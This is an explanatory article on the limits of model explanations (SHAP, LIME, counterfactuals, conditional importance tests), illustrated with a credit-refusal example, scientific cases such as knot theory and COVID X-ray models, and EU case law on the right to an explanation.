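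Balfaqih and Arief retrained each of their models 20 times and compared the lists of the five most important features. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of shared features divided by the number that appear on either list. The average overlap was 0.80 and 0.76 for their two tree ensembles but only 0.38 for one of the neural networks. The average between different types of model was 0.44, roughly the overlap of two lists that share three features, although the models' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP attributions can differ between types of model even when the models agree on the predictions.

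These kinds of instability have different consequences for the applicant. If two runs on the same model disagree, at least one is inaccurate. If the explanation changes because the lender retrained the model, both versions may be correct, but only the version for the model that made the decision explains the refusal. That explanation isn't a reliable guide to the next model or to what causes people to default.

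### Did someone choose it among rivals?

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), the best-known study of disagreement between methods, compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on six types of model and four data sets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data about criminal defendants, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the seven features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. Disagreement was worse for a model that sorts news articles. Among the 11 most important words, most pairs of methods gave the same word the same rank less than 10% of the time. For images, agreement depended on the size of the pieces being scored. LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 on patches of the image, while two of the gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 on individual pixels.

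Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 data scientists and researchers pairs of explanations that strongly disagreed, and asked which ones they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP 67% of the time it was offered and one of the gradient methods only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, 12 either used personal rules of thumb or had no clear way to decide. Choosing the explanation that matches intuition is particularly worrying because it tends to hide cases where the model does something unexpected.

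*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares SHAP and LIME on a narrower task, predicting credit risk. The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but ranked only 20 of the 28 pairs of these eight in the same order. LIME's top feature, home ownership, ranked eleventh with SHAP. In this study, agreement was higher between models than between methods. With SHAP, two models shared an average of 8.6 of their top ten features. Models agreed much less in the freight study, so their agreement probably depends a good deal on the data.

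Two explanations can disagree and both be correct. In the credit example, the missing guarantor scored −0.5 compared with one approved applicant and 0 compared with another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that a disagreement between methods is informative only if they share a value function and a baseline, among other things, and recommends checking first that they explain the same output and divide the case into the same features. *XALIGN* (2026), which compares two versions of SHAP with LIME on German credit data, treats agreement between methods as evidence that a result is not an artefact of one technique. But both versions of SHAP use Shapley's formula, so their agreement with each other is weaker evidence than their agreement with LIME.

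A lender can exploit this choice of explanations without stating anything false. For the refused applicant, it can pick from two sufficient reasons, two nearest counterfactuals and any number of SHAP comparisons. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* reviews earlier research that found providers can also make models yield harmless-looking explanations. Checking that an explanation is true and stable would not reveal that the lender had picked it from several. The applicant would need to know that the lender had fixed the method, its settings and the reference population before seeing the case.

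### Does it narrow down what happens in other cases?

Someone who acts on an explanation usually assumes something about other cases, such as how the model would treat the same person with a higher income. Since the credit example has only eight cases, we can count how many rules are consistent with each explanation. The decision column can be filled in 2⁸ = 256 ways, each a different rule, and half of these rules refuse the applicant.

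| What the applicant learns | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| The refusal alone | 128 |
| A past default is enough for refusal | 16 |
| A clean record and sufficient income would have secured the loan | 64 |
| The same, and no single change would have | 8 |
| The exact SHAP scores, with each feature at 50% | 1 |

The SHAP scores provide the most information here. Only the lender's actual rule gives this applicant those three scores, so someone who received them could reconstruct the whole table. The result is very different when features can take infinitely many values and the model can be arbitrarily complex.

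*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026, makes this precise. P is the set of models that could have produced the prediction, given what the recipient already knows about the model, and E is the subset of P that would also have produced the explanation. For n randomly drawn cases, one list contains every combination of outputs that the models in P could give, and a second list does the same for E. The explanation is informative if, for all large enough n, there is a positive chance that the list for E lacks a combination in the list for P. It is uninformative if the two lists are almost surely identical for every n. In that case, whichever cases the recipient wonders about, the explanation rules out nothing that the prediction left open.

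For example, suppose a recipient learns the model's output at x₀ and its gradient s there, but otherwise knows only that the model is differentiable. Take any n other cases and any differentiable function g with the right output at x₀. Because there are only finitely many other cases, some small ball around x₀ contains none of them. Now define

h(x) = g(x) + b(x) · ( s − ∇g(x₀) ) · ( x − x₀ ),

where b is a smooth function that equals 1 near x₀ and 0 outside the ball. At x₀ the added term is zero, so h has the right output, and its gradient there is s. At the n other cases, h equals g. Since g could have had any outputs at those cases, the gradient has ruled out nothing about them.

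To solve this problem, the recipient also needs a limit on how fast the model's slope changes. A limit on how steep the model can be is not enough, because the slope could still change abruptly next to x₀. Suppose the applicant's score is 0.40, the threshold for approval is 0.60, and the score rises at a rate of 0.10 per thousand dollars of income. If this rate can change by at most 0.02 with each further thousand, an extra $3,000 brings the score to 0.70, give or take 0.02 × 3²/2 = 0.09. The score would be at least 0.61, so the applicant would be approved. Without the limit on how fast the slope changes, the same gradient would not guarantee any particular score, even for an extra $1 of income.

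The paper proves similar results for other explanations, assuming that the features are numerical and that no exact combination of values has positive probability.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes | Functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate |
| SHAP with marginal averaging | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
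| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor without exceptions | | Trees of any depth |
| Arbitrary counterfactual | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, and functions with bounded slopes if the recipient also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

SHAP scores depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with x₀. Randomly drawn cases almost never share an exact value, and a deep enough tree can give each of them its own tiny branch without affecting the scores. The same is true even for models that add up one function per feature, where SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly. But a tree of depth K has at most 2^K different outputs, so it cannot give every case in a large enough sample its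 own branch.

An arbitrary counterfactual shows the decision at a single point, and a complex model could decide differently right beside it. The nearest counterfactual establishes the decision for a whole region, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. Most programs that search for counterfactuals do not prove that the ones they find are the nearest, so their results count as arbitrary.

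Exact rules do well for the same reason. A rule such as "income below 30,000 and a past default lead to refusal", if proved to have no exceptions, determines the prediction for every case it covers. But a sufficient reason that fixes a numerical feature at one exact value may cover almost nobody else, which would make it uninformative for complex models by this definition. Rocha Filho and colleagues widen the values into ranges, which makes the rule informative again. An informative rule can still be of little use, as with the proofs for large image networks that fix more than half of the pixels and cover very few other images.

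Collecting more explanations does not help with the uninformative combinations. The paper shows that any finite number of gradients, SHAP explanations, arbitrary counterfactuals or non-overlapping anchors with exceptions still leaves the outputs on other cases open, even if the provider is honest and computes everything perfectly.

The definition is strict because it counts only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Suppose an anchor covers half of all applicants and is right for 99% of those it covers. By this definition, it is uninformative for trees of any depth, because a finite sample could consist entirely of exceptions. But the recipient can infer that a random applicant covered by the rule has a 99% chance of getting the stated decision, which is often enough. SHAP scores come with no such percentage, so the result is more damaging for them. The paper leaves conclusions that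 hold with high probability to future research.

Lenders that use simple models can make their explanations informative by telling people how simple the models are. But they need to describe the whole model, because a boosted-tree model may add up hundreds of shallow trees, and a single tree with the same outputs could be very deep.

### What "no better than guessing" means for attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attribution can be used to determine how the model's output changes when one feature moves within a certain range of its current value, for instance whether a higher income raises the score.

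Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. "Complete" is another name for Shapley's efficiency property: the attributions add up to the whole gap. "Linear" means here that if a model adds up one function per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference population includes some values outside the range in question.
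- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

A model with a single feature shows the idea of the proof. The attribution is then the applicant's score minus the average score. Suppose the applicant's score is 0.4, the average is 0.3, and the score rises with income at incomes near the applicant's. The attribution is +0.1. Changing the model only for people with very different incomes can raise the average to 0.5, which makes the attribution −0.1 without changing how the model treats the applicant or anyone with a similar income. In the same way, one can build a model whose score falls with income near the applicant and give it either attribution.

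To state the result, Bilodeau and colleagues borrow two terms from statistics. Someone uses the attribution to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour in the worst case among models that have it, and specificity is the probability of correctly reporting its absence in the worst case among models that lack it. The theorem says that

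specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5 each, and always answering yes gives a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. These strategies ignore the model, yet no way of reading the attribution can guarantee a better combination. "No better than guessing" therefore describes what can be guaranteed across all models of the type in question. It doesn't mean that attributions are wrong half the time in practice.

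They also trained ten neural networks on each of several standard data sets and tested how well attributions predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, within a tenth of the feature's range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing. On simple tables, plain gradients, a smoothed version of them and LIME could do better, but on images all the methods were comparable to guessing. These experiments are stronger evidence against everyday use of attributions than the theorem is, because the models came from ordinary training and were not designed to make the methods fail.

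The recipient of an explanation can use gradients to reliably answer questions about small enough changes. This is consistent with the result that gradients are uninformative, because without a limit on how fast the slope changes, the recipient cannot know how small is small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to define their question precisely and then query the model about it directly. In their experiments, they found the right answers by trying 20 evenly spaced values of the feature and looking at the outputs. Anyone with query access can do the same, and testing one feature takes few queries. The number grows quickly for combinations of features, which the refused applicant would need to test. Trying 20 values for each of two features takes 400 queries.

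### Proofs that outsiders can check

An applicant who receives a proved explanation still has to trust the program that proved it. Anyone with query access can test a counterexample, but a proof that none exists is harder to check. Many SAT solvers can write out such a proof step by step, so that a much smaller and simpler program can check it. A bug in the solver would then lead to a rejected proof instead of a false explanation. But the proofs can be very long, and the checker must also confirm that the constraints describe the model correctly.

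Another remedy is to verify the explainer itself. Its developers write a mathematical proof that the program always returns a correct answer, and a proof assistant checks the proof. One proof covers all explanations, but the developers may have to redo part of it whenever they change the program. The proof also covers only the verified components, so an explainer that calls an unverified solver still needs a way to check the solver's answers.

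Neither remedy helps an applicant who cannot see the model, because the lender could prove a statement about one model and make decisions with another. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with two cryptographic tools. The first is a commitment, a short code the lender publishes that binds it to the model's parameters without revealing them. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the applicant verify that a calculation was done correctly with those parameters, also without revealing them.

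In ExpProof, the lender first commits to the model and a secret random number. Each applicant sends their data and a random number of their own. The two numbers together determine the artificial cases that LIME generates, so neither side can pick convenient ones. The lender returns the prediction, the LIME explanation and a proof that both came from the committed model. The proof shows that the reported coefficients are close enough to the best possible fit, because repeating all of LIME's calculations inside the proof would be slow. In tests with neural networks and standard LIME, the lender needed at most 1.5 minutes to generate a proof, and the applicant could check it in 0.12 seconds. The proofs were at most 13 kilobytes.

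This prevents the lender from switching models or tampering with the calculation, but LIME's weaknesses remain. With a small neighbourhood, LIME gives all three facts in the credit example a coefficient of 0, and ExpProof would certify those zeros. Yadav and colleagues offer a variant that first looks for the closest point with a different decision and runs LIME there, so that the sample includes both outcomes. The lender can still choose favourable settings before committing to them, and the proof cannot show that the applicant's data are accurate.

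In principle, zero-knowledge proofs work for any statement with a proof that a computer can check quickly, not just for LIME explanations. A lender could therefore prove that a past default is sufficient for refusal while keeping its model secret, provided the underlying proof is short enough. This proof would be more useful than a certified LIME explanation because it would show that the model refuses every applicant with a past default.

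Lenders could also publish robustness bounds to supply information that many explanations lack. If a lender proves that its score can rise by at most 0.05 per thousand dollars of income, an applicant who is 0.2 below the threshold knows that no raise under $4,000 will be enough on its own. Yadav and colleagues describe a related bound, the distance within which no prediction changes, which a developer could prove once and commit to. But a single distance for all applicants can be no larger than the distance for the applicant closest to the threshold, so it may be close to zero. A separate bound for each applicant would be more useful, but the lender would have to compute each one.

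## Using explanations as scientific evidence

Even if a lender proved that its model refuses everyone with a past default, this would not show that such people repay their loans less often than others. Scientists who explain a model usually want to learn about the world it describes, so they need to distinguish three claims.

| Claim | What can support it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature | A proof, or queries that change the feature | The tested model is the one in question |
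| The feature helps to predict the outcome in the population | A conditional importance test on new data | The data represent the population, and the test's artificial values are realistic |
| The feature causes the outcome | A randomised experiment, or observational data with a causal model | Proper randomisation, or no unmeasured common causes |

An overfitted model uses features that predict nothing in new data. Even a feature that does predict an outcome may not cause it. Fever, for example, helps to predict an infection but does not cause it. A cause can also be useless for prediction. If education affects repayment only through income, it does not improve the prediction once the model has the applicant's income.

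*Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models* (2025) relates importance scores to the average effect of a treatment on people with given characteristics. A researcher who reads a score as such an effect must still assume that no unmeasured factor influences both the treatment and the outcome.

### What a good model can show about the world

A model trained to minimise squared error approximates E[Y | X], the average outcome among cases with the same features. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use this fact to decide which questions a model can help answer. If a researcher could answer a question using a perfect model and some knowledge of how the features are distributed, a good model gives an approximate answer. If even a perfect model would not be enough, no explanation method will help.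 This is the case for causal questions unless the researcher adds causal assumptions.

One example uses data on students in Portuguese schools. A researcher wants to know how grades in Portuguese relate to grades in mathematics, both on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model that uses only the Portuguese grade predicts 0.77 more points in mathematics for each extra point in Portuguese. A neural network that uses all the available features predicts better on new students, with a mean squared error of 8.9 instead of 16.0, but its individual weights don't correspond to anything about students. The researcher therefore specifies the quantity she wants to estimate, the average mathematics grade among students with a given Portuguese grade, and estimates it by averaging the network's predictions over those students.

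The estimate is fairly certain for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Few students have grades outside this range, so the true average there may be far from the estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, not from the averaging. The confidence bands also rest on the assumption that the training method would find the best possible model on average across training sets, which Freiesleben and colleagues admit nobody can test.

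The researcher could answer this question without a neural network by averaging the students' actual mathematics grades. A model is more useful when she wants to know whether a feature adds information that the other features don't provide.

### Marginal or conditional importance

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature's association with the outcome unconditional, or marginal, if knowing that feature alone improves the prediction. The association is conditional if the feature improves the prediction for someone who already knows the other features. A doctor who wants to drop an expensive blood test from a panel needs to know the conditional association.

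Either kind can exist without the other. If the outcome equals X₁ and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁, then X₂ predicts the outcome on its own but adds no information once X₁ is known. If the outcome is 1 exactly when two fair coin tosses differ, neither toss predicts it alone, but together they determine it.

The best-known measure, permutation importance, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and records how much the model's error rises. Shuffling breaks the feature's links with the other features as well as with the outcome, which can make useless features look important. In an example from Ewald and colleagues, the outcome Y and the feature X₁ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. X₂ is an exact copy of X₁, and the model outputs X₁ − X₂. The output is always 0, which is the best possible prediction, and the mean squared error is 1. After X₁ is shuffled, the output is the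 difference between two unrelated values and has a variance of 2. The error rises to 3, so X₁ gets an importance of 2 although it is independent of the outcome.

Ordinary training can produce such models. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model explained 99.7% of the variance in test data. It included the term 0.36X₁ − 0.36X₂, where X₁ and X₂ were almost identical features unrelated to the outcome. Permutation importance marked both as relevant.

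Conditional importance replaces a feature only with values that are plausible given the other features. In the example with the exact copy, the only plausible replacement for X₁ is the value of X₂, so the output stays at 0 and the importance is also 0.

Ewald and colleagues accept permutation importance as evidence of a marginal association only under strong independence assumptions. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) gives counterexamples in which features have a marginal association but zero permutation importance, and others in which features have nonzero permutation importance but no marginal association. It is probably better to measure a marginal association directly, without a model.

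### A conditional importance test, step by step

Watson and Wright (2019), in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*, turn conditional importance into a significance test called the conditional predictive impact. It works with any type of model:

1. Train the model on one part of the data and keep the rest for testing.
2. Generate a substitute for the feature, called a knockoff, without looking at the outcome. The knockoff must relate to the other features exactly as the real feature does, so that swapping the two would leave the joint distribution of all the features and knockoffs unchanged.
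3. For each test case i, compute Δᵢ, the model's error with the knockoff minus its error with the real value. The model is not retrained.
4. Test whether the average of Δ is greater than zero.

The null hypothesis is that the model's expected error with the real feature is at least as large as with the knockoff. Rejecting it means the real values contain information about the outcome that the other features lack.

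Suppose a model predicts the severity of a disease from several blood markers, and we test one marker on six new patients.

| Patient | Error with real value | Error with knockoff | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The average of Δ is 0.3. For small samples, Watson and Wright use an exact test. If it makes no difference whether the model gets the real value or the knockoff, each patient's two errors could just as easily have been swapped, which would reverse the sign of Δ. Six patients give 2⁶ = 64 equally likely combinations of signs. Only three of these have an average of at least 0.3: the observed one, the one where every Δ is positive, and the one where patient 4 has +0.1 and patient 6 has −0.1. The p-value is 3/64, or 0.047, just under the usual threshold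 of 0.05.

For larger samples they use a t-test, which divides the average by its standard error. For these six patients, that gives 0.3/0.106 = 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.02, but the t-test is unreliable with a sample this small.

A researcher who tests ten markers needs a stricter p-value limit than 0.05, for the same reason as an auditor who tests many rules. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by ten, which gives 0.005. With six patients, the smallest possible p-value is 1/64, or about 0.016, so no marker could pass, however useful it was.

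*xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) applies the test to simulated data where the right answer is known. The outcome is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. The feature x₂ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁ but no effect of its own, and x₄ is irrelevant. The table gives the results for random forests.

| Feature | Permutation importance | Conditional predictive impact | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
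| x₁ | 6.67 | 3.06 | below 0.001 |
| x₂ | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| x₃ | 1.82 | 1.87 | below 0.001 |
| x₄ | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.40 |

The conditional test finds no significant contribution from x₂. With real data, a p-value of 0.11 would not prove that a feature is useless, because the sample may be too small or the model too weak. In Watson and Wright's simulations, the test kept false positives at the intended 5% and detected real effects well, except when it used a linear model and the effects were nonlinear.

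The result also depends on the knockoffs. Watson and Wright cite proofs that no method generates good knockoffs efficiently for every distribution, and that no test of conditional independence is valid for every distribution. *Semi-knockoffs* (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026) offers a newer test with weaker requirements. For continuous features, it needs an estimate of conditional averages rather than the full distribution, and it doesn't require setting data aside for testing.

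A significant result does not establish a mechanism. Watson and Wright used 94 tumour samples to test whether each of 2,609 gene sets could distinguish an aggressive type of breast cancer from other types, and 660 sets were significant. Almost all of the top results came from cancer studies or other relevant research. But only 33% of the gene sets derived from breast cancer research were significant, compared with 25% of all sets, so many of the significant results may reflect broad differences between tumours.

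### Retraining the model

The test so far applies to one trained model. Burk and colleagues distinguish a feature's importance to such a model from its importance to a training method and its importance in the population. Measuring importance to a training method requires retraining on different samples, while measuring importance in the population requires a model close to the best possible one.

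Researchers often retrain a model on random subsamples of the same data and compute a confidence interval from the spread of the results. The usual formula makes this interval too narrow because the subsamples overlap. A standard correction multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + m·n₂/n₁, where m is the number of subsamples and n₂/n₁ is the ratio of test cases to training cases. With 25 subsamples and 90% of the data used for training, the correction nearly doubles the interval's width.

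Even a carefully computed interval doesn't help if it measures the wrong quantity. When Burk and colleagues computed the permutation importance of x₂ for boosted trees, the corrected interval ran from 0.0005 to 0.0017, which excludes zero even though x₂ adds nothing beyond what x₁ provides.

Another common method retrains the model without the feature and measures how much worse the predictions become. In the same article, this method gave tiny p-values for both x₂ and x₄, even after correction for multiple testing. This is probably because a random forest's default settings depend on the number of features, so removing even a useless feature can make the forest worse. Ewald and colleagues' guarantee for this method requires the best possible model both with and without the feature, and these forests evidently did not meet that condition.

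If a researcher chose a feature after seeing the results, its importance should count as a hypothesis, even if it is well estimated. Testing it requires new data, or an experiment if the claim is about causes.

### Equally accurate models with different stories

Retraining may not reveal how much a feature's importance can vary among models that fit the data equally well. Suppose the outcome is X₁ + X₃, where X₁ and X₃ are independent with variance 1, and X₂ is an exact copy of X₁. Any model of the form aX₁ + (1 − a)X₂ + X₃ predicts perfectly. The permutation importance of X₁ is 2a², so it depends on which of these models the researcher has.

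| Model | X₁ | X₂ | X₁ and X₂ shuffled together | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₃ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ½X₁ + ½X₂ + X₃ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| X₂ + X₃ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A scientist using the first model would report that X₁ matters and X₂ doesn't, and one using the last would report the opposite. This problem arose in the retrained breast cancer models, where two measurements of cell nuclei kept changing places.

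One remedy is to report the range of each variable's importance across all models that are about equally accurate. Watson and Wright mention one such measure, model class reliance, which has probabilistic bounds. When a is between 0 and 1, importance ranges from 0 to 2 for X₁ and X₂ and is exactly 2 for X₃. We can therefore conclude from the data that X₃ matters, but not which of the two copies does. Shuffling both copies together gives an importance of 2 in every model, so the information they share matters as much as X₃. Conditional importance would be 0 for each copy, and a scientist who dropped both on that basis could no longer explain half of the outcome's variance.

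Retraining can miss this range completely. Many training methods penalise large coefficients and would produce the middle model every time. The importance of X₁ would then be 0.5 in every training run, even though models with 0 and 2 fit equally well.

The range depends on which models the researcher allows and how much accuracy those models may lose. Without the limits on a, X₁ could have any importance from 0 upwards. A very wide range may therefore result as much from allowing many models as from a gap in the data.

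### From an attribution to a theorem

In the best-documented success, mathematicians drew a hypothesis from an explanation and then proved a version of it. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with algebraic quantities, such as a whole number called the signature, and with measurements of the curved geometry of the space around them. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between these two kinds of description (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

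They trained a neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, compared with a baseline of 25%. To see which measurements mattered, they computed how strongly the network's error responded to a small change in each one, averaged over many knots, and repeated this for ten retrained networks. The error responded most strongly to the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ and to a real number λ, which together describe the shape of a torus around the knot. A new network given only these three measurements was about as accurate as the original, which confirmed that the others added little.

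The mathematicians then combined the three numbers into a quantity they called the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ).

A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78%. For the stevedore knot, λ is 3.93 and μ is 0.72 + 1.02i, so the slope is 1.83. Its signature σ is 0. Another knot has a slope of −18.6 and a signature of −8. For both knots, the slope is within 3 of twice the signature.

Their first conjecture was that the gap between 2σ and the slope is less than a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. Several large data sets supported it, but it was false. The researchers generated nearly 36,000 knots of a special kind in order to challenge the conjecture, and some of them were counterexamples. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved a corrected version for every hyperbolic knot K:

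|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c · vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Here vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow that space gets. The injectivity radius was also among the next most important measurements in the attributions. Experiments suggest that c = 0.3 may be enough.

Davis (2021), in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, argues that the neural network played only a small part. Conventional statistics would probably have found the same pattern in data on 2.7 million knots with a dozen features, three of them relevant. People chose the candidate measurements, devised the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. This is a good argument against crediting deep learning with the discovery, but it doesn't affect the theorem, which would be equally true if the attributions had been a lucky guess. Misleading attributions would have wasted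 some of the mathematicians' time, but they could not have produced a false theorem.

### Chest X-rays and the wrong kind of evidence

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers reported models that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to show that such models relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals. According to *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, these shortcuts included left and right side markers, annotations, and image borders.

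The way researchers had collected the images made this likely. Suppose 90% of the images of COVID-19 patients have a certain marker printed by the hospital, but only 10% of the other images do. A model that uses only the marker is then right 90% of the time, including on new images from the same sources. In a hospital that prints the marker on every image, the same model classifies every patient as having COVID-19. If a tenth of the patients there have the disease, its accuracy falls to 10%.

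A conditional importance test on the original data could correctly show that the marker helps to predict the disease in that collection of images, even though it doesn't among patients in general. Recognizing this takes some knowledge of hospitals, as with the word "portable" in Rudin's example. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* describes a COVID-19 model that relied heavily on a letter "R" in the corner of an X-ray, and suggests why the letter might be associated with the disease. Newer machines or hospitals in badly affected regions may have printed it more often, and staff may have placed it differently for patients who were lying face down.

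DeGrave and colleagues warn that accuracy at another hospital does not rule out a shortcut either, since the same one may work there too. In a later study, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, the highlighted areas included the lower lungs and the outline of the heart, but also breathing tubes, monitor wires and annotations. Tubes and wires are more common in very ill patients, so they could remain good predictors at many hospitals.

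A highlighted area suggests, but does not prove, that the model uses it. Researchers can test this by removing the marker from some images, adding it to others and checking whether the predictions change. The X-ray studies needed much weaker evidence than the knot research would have needed without a proof, because showing that the models used something irrelevant to the disease was enough to discredit them.

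### Should scientists reassess findings based on SHAP?

Létoffé and colleagues argue that the most significant conclusions in the many publications that build on SHAP "ought to be reassessed". They are replying to a defence of SHAP that cites its contribution to discoveries in leading journals and the original paper's more than 34,000 citations. They say that popularity cannot show that a method is rigorous, and that asking experts whether its results look right is error-prone when models are complex.

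Their counterexamples concern single predictions, whereas scientists often average the absolute scores over many cases. In the two-feature model described earlier, the deciding feature scores 0 for the case in question, but its average absolute score across all four possible cases is 1/4, so it would still show up in a summary of the whole model.

A better reason to reassess some findings based on SHAP is that, as Ewald and colleagues note, SHAP scores depend only on the model's predictions and not on the true outcomes. For example, the model that outputs X₁ − X₂ uses two identical features that are unrelated to the outcome. If both features equal 2, SHAP with marginal averaging gives them scores of +2 and −2, although the model predicts 0 for everyone. A chart of average absolute scores would show both features as influential, even though neither is related to the outcome. Replacing SHAP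 with the sufficiency-based scores that Létoffé and colleagues prefer would not solve this problem, because those scores also describe the model.

How much this weakens a paper's findings depends on how the paper used SHAP. If biologists used it to choose a gene to switch off, and the experiment had the predicted effect, the experiment is the evidence for their finding. A misleading score may have led them to overlook a better candidate, but it doesn't undermine the finding. If a paper presents the highest-scoring features as the drivers of a disease without further testing, the scores are its main evidence. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) cites several papers in high-impact journals that used importance measures, including Shapley values, to explain the mechanisms behind observational data, and warns that most of these measures were designed for other purposes.

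The call by Létoffé and colleagues is therefore too broad, but it is reasonable for papers whose conclusions depend entirely on the scores. The most urgent cases are papers that make causal claims from a single model trained on strongly correlated features. Researchers who still have their data could often use it to check claims about prediction, by running a conditional test and comparing several equally accurate models. Causal claims would need an experiment or a defensible causal model.

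## Meeting a legal duty to explain a decision

The law often requires a lender that refuses an applicant to explain the decision, whereas scientists can leave a doubtful explanation out of a paper. These legal duties differ in what the applicant must receive and when, but none prescribes a method such as SHAP. The lender therefore has to work out which properties the explanation needs before choosing a method.

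### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 prohibits these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can also request "meaningful information about the logic involved".

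Many lenders buy credit scores from agencies. Banks used to refer refused applicants to the agency, which would reply that the bank had made the decision, as Hubrig (2026) recounts in the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"). The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score already counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

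In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what the person must then receive. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

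The CJEU held that people in CK's position have a genuine right to an explanation, with these requirements:

- The explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. If Dun & Bradstreet made a separate, unfavourable assessment of CK, it has to explain that one.
- The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A press release, the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also understand how it used them.
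- The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easy to access.
- It must give the person enough understanding to contest the decision.

Handing over the algorithm does not meet these requirements. The CJEU held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, and that a model's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it. An expert appointed by the Viennese court had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check for consistency. The CJEU did not adopt these proposals. But it objected to complexity, so a lender whose whole rule fits into one plain sentence could presumably just state the rule.

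The CJEU also made a remark that favours counterfactuals. For profiling like CK's, the Viennese court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation is optional, and the CJEU did not specify whether the company should report the nearest change, the easiest one or all of them. As in the example of the law students' grades, the nearest change depends on how one measures distance.

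Some methods, such as LIME, explain a model by building an imitation of it, which may use different features from the model. Their explanations are therefore harder to reconcile with the words "actually applied". A company that uses LIME would at least need to check its statements against the model.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell CK more. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally excluded access that would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see.

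This procedure could fit well with formal explanations. With full access to the lender's model, the authority's experts could prove that a past default is enough for a refusal. The applicant would receive only the proved statement, and the model would stay secret. The zero-knowledge proofs described earlier could achieve something similar without showing the model to the authority, but the CJEU's procedure requires the company to give the authority the actual information.

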